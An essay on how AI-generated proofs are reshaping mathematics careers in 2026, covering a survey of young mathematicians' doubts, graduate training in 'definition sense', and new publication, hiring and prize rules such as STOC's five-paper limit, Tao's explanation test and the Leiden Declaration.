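The respondents were volunteers, and most were in the United States. The three researchers warn that the sample does not represent the whole profession, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). Worried people were probably more likely to answer. If they were twice as likely as others to do so, a sample showing 70 per cent would come from a population in which 54 per cent felt that way. If they were three times as likely, the figure would be 44 per cent. Many people would therefore be discouraged even if self-selection were strong.

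The survey is limited more by its question than by its sample, because the question asked only about the direction of change. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 per cent counts the same as someone who has given up hope of staying. Radar Digital reports that 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI but only 8 per cent had decided to. The survey also came too early to measure the effect of the Riemann proof. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter who spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer, some of them incoming graduate students, was surprised that many were optimistic.

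The written answers describe damage to parts of training that could have survived AI. DeepTech reports that some supervisors responded to students' questions by telling them to ask the AI. Several professors had sent one young researcher AI-generated proofs to check. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had spent months on, and everyone agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group an AI-generated proof.

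Some respondents no longer list future directions at the end of their papers, in case somebody gives those problems to a model. This is anecdotal, but it is more direct evidence of secrecy than the warnings that followed the Navier–Stokes dispute. Leaving out the lists also affects teaching, because supervisors use them to find starter problems.

More than half the respondents would leave if research consisted only of digesting machine proofs, even though their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty. Solving problems came third. One respondent compared an AI proof to a soundly built bridge between two mountain peaks, and said that someone who has never climbed through the valley will not know why the bridge has to be there. Others doubted that anyone would fund large numbers of young people to explain machine proofs,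 or that young people would have that job for long before AI took it over.

Daniel Litt, quoted in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), fears that the long-term result could be a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". The people now deciding whether to leave mathematics would have trained the next generation.

### Whether students can start with theory

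If students can no longer get started by solving open problems, departments could try to train theory builders directly. Glickenstein (2026) suggests part of a method in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*. He wants programmes to teach and assess mathematical judgment openly, including "definition sense", the ability to tell whether a definition is natural, too weak, too strong or equivalent to another. Students would compare definitions, test them on examples and design their own.

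An assignment might compare two definitions of a prime. Under the first, a prime is a number above 1 that cannot be split into smaller factors. Under the second, a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. The definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers but not for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Here 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 divides the second product but neither of its factors, so it fails the second definition. It still cannot be split, because a proper factor would need a² + 5b² = 2, which has no integer solution. Dedekind developed his theory of ideals in response to failures like this one.

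The example shows that students can practise working with definitions, but they need technique to do it. They have to try factorising numbers in the new system to discover that the two definitions disagree there. Koberda argues on these grounds that judgment depends on technical competence, and that a person without it cannot tell a conceptual obstacle from a technical one, or a natural generalisation from an artificial one. He distinguishes productive offloading, which removes drudgery, from premature offloading, which gives a machine the task that would have taught the student the skill. The same use of AI can be productive for a professor and premature for a beginner. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career".

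Gowers also thinks that solving hard problems gives people an insight into problem solving that they could not get from reading solutions, and that they will use AI better as a result. Tao describes a similar benefit from reading difficult papers. As a young man he filled a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. A human author's awkward passages often mark the difficult steps, and an AI system may smooth them out.

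All this testimony comes from people who trained without AI, so they cannot compare their training with one that uses it. Koberda admits it is not yet clear whether AI offers a shortcut past the long hours of problem solving.

The careers of famous theorists don't show that students need years of problem solving before they build theory. Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in his doctoral thesis, and he had a hard conjecture to test them on. As a student, Grothendieck took up 14 questions that Laurent Schwartz and Jean Dieudonné had left open at the end of a paper, and soon solved them. In both cases problems and theory developed together, which suggests teaching them together. Students could practise technique on solved problems, without AI, and start designing definitions in their first year.

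This would make theory building a realistic goal for more students, but most would probably graduate before anyone could tell whether their definitions were useful.

### Advice to departments

Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September 2026 to discuss the mathematics PhD. All but one came from American universities, and a panel of graduate students and postdocs also took part. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions. The accompanying reading list includes Glickenstein's paper, Tao's essay on the goals of mathematics and Thurston's essay on understanding.

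Glickenstein would keep the existing examinations but change the questions. Students would normally take timed qualifying exams, which come before the thesis, without AI. These exams would include tasks such as finding the first false step in a proof or restoring a missing hypothesis. In research, students could use AI with their committee's approval if they disclosed it and checked the output independently.

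The most detailed advice on supervising comes from a group of symplectic geometers. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) advises supervisors to test a proposed problem on AI, as they would search the literature for an existing solution. It also advises them neither to forbid AI nor to force students to use it. Thesis topics may become more open-ended, and the geometers expect examiners to ask for more independence and creativity in return.

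The group tells students to keep the prompts and answers behind any mathematical idea they get from AI, to master every result they include, and not to give a commercial model a collaborator's unpublished work without consent. It also warns students against working alone with the AI, and urges them to talk regularly to their supervisors and to build research contacts early through conferences and visits.

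The geometers want institutions to pay for the tools. According to DeepTech, more than 60 per cent of the people in the MIT survey who used AI for research paid for their own subscriptions, and about 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month. That is $2,400 a year from a student's or postdoc's income, often for a tool they do not enjoy using.

Several of these proposals rely more on conversation. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want graduate education to give more weight to talks, oral examinations and collaborative work. Etingof had already advised students, in guidelines for beginners he posted at MIT in May, to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI, and an oral examiner could check whether they had done so.

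Koberda would give the thesis defence much more weight. Examiners might change a hypothesis and ask what fails. In McKay's proof of Cauchy's theorem, for example, repeatedly moving the first entry of a list to the end produces p different lists, unless all the entries are equal. An examiner could ask what happens if p is 4. The list a, b, a, b returns to its original order after two moves instead of four, so the counting argument fails. The statement McKay was proving is still true for 4, as Georg Frobenius showed by other means. A student who had only memorised the theorem would probably not know why the proof needs a prime.

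Questions in an oral thesis defence are hard to answer by repeating a chatbot's words, but they also favour people who are quick and confident. Koberda warns that personality, language and disability can affect how a student performs, so he wants the defence to be one piece of evidence among several. The thesis would still normally contain a substantial mathematical contribution, along with an account of how the problem arose, which approaches failed and what the student delegated to machines.

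## New rules for publication, hiring and prizes

Journals, hiring committees and prize juries, unlike thesis examiners, mostly judge people they have never questioned, and they have relied on published theorems instead. In 2026 a few of these bodies began to change their rules, and individual mathematicians proposed many more changes. Most of the new and proposed rules are not yet binding.

| Rule | Where it comes from | Status in early December 2026 |
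|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author, all public and named, each with a video | STOC, a computer science conference | In force for 2027, as an experiment |
| At most two new papers a month per person | arXiv | In force since 1 October |
| Disclosure of AI use, and credit only for humans | Leiden Declaration | Voluntary |
| No publication unless the authors can explain the result to experts | Terence Tao | Proposed |
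| At most three recent works per job candidate | A group of computer science theorists | Proposed, though some European committees already do something similar |
| Credit for exposition, new questions and shared libraries | A summit at Harvard | Proposed |
| Preference for papers written without AI | Max Weinreich | Proposed |
| Publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance before an award | Clay Mathematics Institute | In force, but written before AI could prove such theorems |

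### Five papers and a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where a conference paper counts for about as much as a journal article does in mathematics. Its 2027 rules limit each person to five submissions. Authors must be human and give their names, and one of them must record a video explaining the work. The organisers post every submission publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

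According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI makes it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding it or knowing why anyone cares about it. The programme committee feared a conference full of speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It also feared getting more submissions than it could handle. The 2025 and 2026 editions each drew about 800, and ITCS, another conference in the field, had just grown by 66 per cent. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC now lists 1,665.

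The limit of five therefore did not stop submissions from doubling. It affects only people who would have submitted six or more, and much of the growth may come from people who submit one or two. Each paper also counts towards the limit of every co-author, so four people who always write together can submit five papers between them, while the same four working alone can submit 20. This gives anyone close to the limit a reason to leave a co-author's name off a paper, although the public list makes that easier to notice.

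If each paper needs three reviews, the 99 committee members and their outside helpers have to write about 5,000 reviews, or 50 per member, up from 24 when there were 800 papers. Public posting helps a little, because reviewers can show a paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20- to 30-minute video talk by a listed author who is visible on screen. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member.

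Nobody can interrupt a recording, so an author can rehearse a script written by a model until it sounds fluent. The video will mostly identify authors who have not prepared. Preparing will probably teach authors something about their own paper, which is part of what the committee wants.

The instructions suit solved problems somewhat better than theories, since the speaker has to describe the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Someone who has built a framework would have to present it as the answer to a problem. STOC's call for papers suits theory better, since it encourages papers that raise important problems and gives substantial weight to exposition. The committee may reject a paper without a full review if its central ideas are too hard to find.

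### Explaining a result to experts

In August, Tao proposed a stricter test, under which authors should publish a result only if they can show that they could give experts a clear and correct talk about it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has checked it. He would let journals use software to filter out submissions that lack verification, attribution or a coherent explanation, but he would keep human referees.

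The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably have failed Tao's test when it came out, because Levent Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of one of its main subjects. Jack Thorne lectured on the proof less than two weeks later, but he is not one of its authors. Under Tao's test, the paper would have to wait until Alpöge had mastered the proof himself.

People could still use the theorem if the paper were held back, because Lean has certified it. The test would therefore control who gets the honour of publication. That may be enough to change behaviour, since people who need jobs care about publication, but it would matter less to companies, which can announce results on their own websites.

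Strong chess players can rely on computer analysis that no grandmaster can fully explain, because they need only the best move. As an objection, this example is weaker for mathematicians, who often want a method they can use elsewhere, than for engineers and others who need only the statement of a theorem.

Of the proposals for publication, Tao's test of whether authors can explain their work probably favours theory the most. People who invent a framework can nearly always explain it, so the test is much easier for them than for someone who obtained a solution from a model and must learn the mathematics before publishing. Authors could easily cheat if editors accepted a prepared talk. Cheating would be much harder if experts could ask questions, but the journal would have to find those experts.

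Lehalle suggests that authors should also explain why they chose their problem and approach, and point out the weak and strong links in their argument. Weak links are the steps that keep the result from being stronger, and strong links are steps that other people could use elsewhere. His example is the Pythagorean theorem, which one author might prove by cutting up areas and another by comparing similar triangles, with each proof leading to different further work. A rule like this would reward general lemmas, which are an ingredient of theory. However, a model could easily write a plausible list of weak and strong links, and only people who tried to use the lemmas would find out whether it was right.

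Journals' precedents for computer-assisted proofs do not quite fit proofs found by AI. While handling Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the *Annals of Mathematics* adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs of exceptional importance. Referees check the human part as usual. For the computer part, they examine the safeguards against errors but do not check every line. The policy assumes that people supplied the ideas and left the calculations to the computer, but if a language model found the whole argument, there may be no human part to referee.

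### Disclosure

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is the closest thing mathematicians have to a general code on AI. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group published it on 2 June 2026. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union (IMU), which awards the Fields Medal, has endorsed it.

The declaration calls on authors to disclose the software and computing resources they used in a separate section of each paper. It holds that credit and responsibility belong only to people. Authors must search for the earlier work that made their result possible, and say so if they cannot trace it properly. The declaration also encourages professional organisations to demand peer review for results that companies announce in press releases or blog posts, and to consider requiring a human description of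 the central argument of any machine proof.

These rules reward honesty and careful scholarship, but nobody enforces them. Disclosure is also easy to manipulate. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist and former department chair, warns that once committees use disclosures to judge people, authors will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. He notes that even before AI, his field had trouble working out who did what because it lists authors alphabetically.

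The rule that only people receive credit is awkward when a model has found a proof from a single prompt. OpenAI's staff, for example, declined to claim the ideas in such proofs. The declaration responds by pointing to the collective human labour behind any AI result, but one person can't easily list that labour on a CV.

The declaration warns that mathematicians may come to choose questions because machines can handle them rather than because experts think them important, but it does not favour theory directly. Its main remedy is public research laboratories independent of industry. These could support theory, but only if their funders do not also want results they can quote.

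Gowers attended the Leiden conference but did not sign. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he fears that nobody will be expert in the mathematics machines produce, and he sees no practical way to slow this development. He would give more credit to people who explain machine results and fit them together than to people who generate them. He thinks mathematicians' future work might be to select results from a vast body of AI mathematics and write books about them.

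Baker sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the quality of the mathematics and ignore how much of it came from AI. He agrees, but points out that hiring, tenure and prize committees have long treated publication in a prestigious journal as evidence of an author's ability. If publication is no longer good evidence of ability, the committees will have to find other evidence.

### Three works and a chalk talk

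Fortnow reports on a statement in which a group of theoretical computer scientists suggests two guidelines for departments. A committee should consider at most three works from since July 2026, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. The committee should also test the candidate's understanding of these works more thoroughly than before, for example through a blackboard talk or longer interviews about the mathematics.

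Limits on how many papers evaluators consider are already common in Europe. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the British national research assessment and the main German and Dutch funding agencies consider only a few publications per person, while the European Research Council considers up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. People who want jobs that ask for three papers learn to care only about their best three, since the committees ignore the rest.

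A limit of three papers reduces the reward for producing many papers but does not remove it. Suppose each paper's quality is a random number from 0 to 100. Someone who writes three papers and submits them all would average 50, while someone who writes 30 and submits the best three would average about 94. If the committee counted papers, the second person would look ten times as productive. With the limit, the second person looks not quite twice as good, and that advantage may still come from a more expensive AI subscription.

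Interviews matter more because they test whether candidates understand their work. A candidate who has generated 30 papers without understanding them will do badly. Someone who has spent two years on a single definition can explain why it is the right one. The guidelines should therefore help theory-builders, who no longer lose out by writing few papers. But the committee still has to decide whether a definition is important before anyone else has used it.

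The July cutoff also treats people differently by age. Established mathematicians can point to many theorems that everyone knows they proved without much help from AI, while someone who starts a PhD now will have only the three.

Etingof and Gerovitch would go further and give up what they call the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete for priority and turn it into jobs and prizes. Committees would look for broad knowledge, judgment, independent vision and the ability to communicate. They would learn about candidates mainly through talks, interviews and sustained conversation, and would expect letter-writers to have spent a lot of time with the people they recommend. A theorem proved with a lot of help from AI would count as much as one proved without it.

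That last rule makes disclosures more reliable, because candidates have no reason to hide how they proved a theorem if committees do not mark down AI-assisted ones. The drawback is that committees learn little about a candidate from a solved problem and must rely almost entirely on conversation. In Fortnow's experience, letters are not much help. He says that writers in computer science tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, so readers have to infer the truth, and that many letters now seem to be AI-generated.

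### Credit for more than the first proof

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop placing most value on the first proof of a result, particularly when an AI system could find it with little work. It also recommends that committees give credit for clear exposition, new questions and conjectures, new research directions, and maintaining shared libraries. Mathematicians who proved a result independently would still get credit for the expertise they gained, even if an AI had published the same result.

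New questions and research directions are part of theory building, so this proposal rewards theory more directly than the others. But the list has about a dozen entries and no weights, so a committee could use it to justify choosing almost any candidate, and applicants would find it hard to know what to work on. Amit Harlev, a PhD student at Cornell, makes a more definite proposal in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026). Harlev wants departments to decide which kinds of work they expect to remain valuable, name them in this year's job advertisements and then hire on that basis.

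One recommendation from the Harvard summit is that papers using a result cite whichever account of it is most helpful to the reader, even if that isn't the original. This would give credit to people who digest proofs. If it had been the custom when Bessis put his best theorem at the bottom of a slide, a younger mathematician could have written it up and received the citations. It would also tempt people to collect citations by having AI systems write polished accounts of many famous theorems.

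The summit also suggests that job applications might include explanatory videos or statements about communication, and that research statements might leave out future plans during the transition. Leaving out those plans would stop readers of an application from feeding a young mathematician's problems to a model, but it would also remove one of the few places where a theory-builder can show good judgment about what to do next.

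*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, predicts that hiring committees will expect candidates to contribute to human understanding and communicate very well. The speakers note that future hiring seasons will show whether this is right.

### Papers without AI

Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. He also wants grants, prizes and conferences for what he calls natural mathematics. About 150 mathematicians wrote to him after his essay began to circulate. Their response led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

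A preference for AI-free papers would mainly help problem-solvers. If a committee could be sure that a candidate had worked without AI, a solved conjecture would again be good evidence of originality.

But committees cannot easily be sure that a candidate works without AI. In the earlier invented example of 100 candidates, AI cut the chance that a randomly chosen problem-solver was original from 83 to 15 per cent. If all 100 say they work without AI and one in ten of them is lying, the chance is about 50 per cent. A little cheating lowers the chance this much because a cheat without original ideas is 45 times as likely to have solved a named problem as an honest candidate without them.

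In Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that people obtained with AI. The question became more pressing after November, because hundreds of theorems now rest on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find. An author who refused to rely on that proof would have to keep stating those theorems as conditional on the hypothesis, even though mathematicians know it is true.

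Barak doesn't think AI-free mathematics can survive as an academic field, because people who care about applications cannot ignore discoveries made with AI. He accepts that recreational and competitive mathematics will have their own standards. Weinreich would answer that departments can at least protect a minority. This more modest aim doesn't require anyone to ignore AI results, but it would still need a definition of AI-free work that committees could check.

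### The price of judging people

Most of these proposals ask committees to spend more time with candidates. Suppose a department has 400 applicants for one post and shortlists 20. For each shortlisted candidate, two members each spend three hours on each of three papers, and four members hold a two-hour discussion. That takes 26 hours per candidate and 520 hours in all, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. Doing the same for all 400 applicants would take that person more than five years.

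The department therefore still needs a quick way to cut 400 applicants to 20. If it does this by counting papers or looking for famous supervisors, the careful interviews can't help the people it has already rejected. Fortnow points out that an AI system could read every application more thoroughly than a committee does, and could even interview candidates about their research. He suspects departments would feel queasy about this. Using AI this way would also let AI companies' products influence who becomes a mathematician, and candidates interviewed remotely could have another AI system supply their answers.

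Time is also short because departments rarely wait for better evidence. Fortnow says they tend to fill a post while they have it, for fear of losing it the next year. The Harvard summit's recommendations may, by its own account, give faculty more work, at least for a while.

Judging people directly also leaves more room for prejudice. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The *Annals* accepted the paper within weeks, and the proof made him famous. Referees could check it without knowing Zhang or liking the way he talked. If his reputation had depended on sustained conversation with leading mathematicians, he would first have needed an invitation to talk with them.

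Proving theorems has never fully protected mathematicians from prejudice, as Julia Robinson's long wait for a post at Berkeley shows. There is good evidence that knowing who wrote a paper changes how people judge it. At a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin sent each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities. STOC has ended anonymous submission despite this risk, partly because its other rules would be hard to apply without names.

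Research on hiring in other occupations has generally found that interviews predict performance better when every candidate gets comparable questions and the interviewers score the answers by a common standard. In mathematics, a panel could ask every candidate the kind of question Koberda suggests for thesis defences. This would be less pleasant than the free-ranging conversation Etingof and Gerovitch seem to have in mind, but fairer, because it would give unknown candidates a better chance. Nobody has yet published results from such interviews for mathematicians.

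### Prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules already contain some safeguards against poorly understood proofs. A solution must appear in a respected refereed publication, at least two years must then pass, and it must have gained general acceptance among mathematicians. Alpöge has released Lean code but no paper, so the two years have not begun. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the institute could not award the prize before mid-2029. The institute has not decided how to treat AI solutions.

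The requirement of general acceptance gives anyone who wants the prize money a reason to help others understand the proof. The requirement is also hard to manipulate, because the institute decides whether mathematicians have accepted a solution. A company could pay experts to study its proof, but if they came to understand it, the rule would have served its purpose.

The Clay rules also allow the institute to honour people whose published insights a solution depends on, and to include them in the award. This could matter for the Navier–Stokes problem, where Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the method and an AI system completed the solution. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute would still have to decide whether it can reward people for a solution they did not complete. Such an award would be a rare case of a prize for a famous problem going to the people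 who developed the method.

The next Fields Medals are due in 2030. By endorsing the Leiden Declaration, the IMU has accepted the principle that credit belongs to people, but this does not settle how much of an AI-assisted theorem a jury should credit to a particular candidate. Weinreich mocks a claim by OpenAI that hundreds of mathematicians will win Fields Medals with its model. At four medals every four years, awarding 200 would take two centuries. The number of medals is fixed, so better tools can only increase the number of people with a theorem that would once have won one.

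Juries that want to reward theory could copy the American Mathematical Society, whose Steele Prizes include one for exposition and another for a paper of proven lasting importance, however old it is. The second prize suits definitions well because the jury can see how other people have used them. Neither prize depends on being first to settle a famous problem. But both are much less famous than the Fields Medal, and a prize for lasting importance usually comes long after a young theory-builder needs a job.
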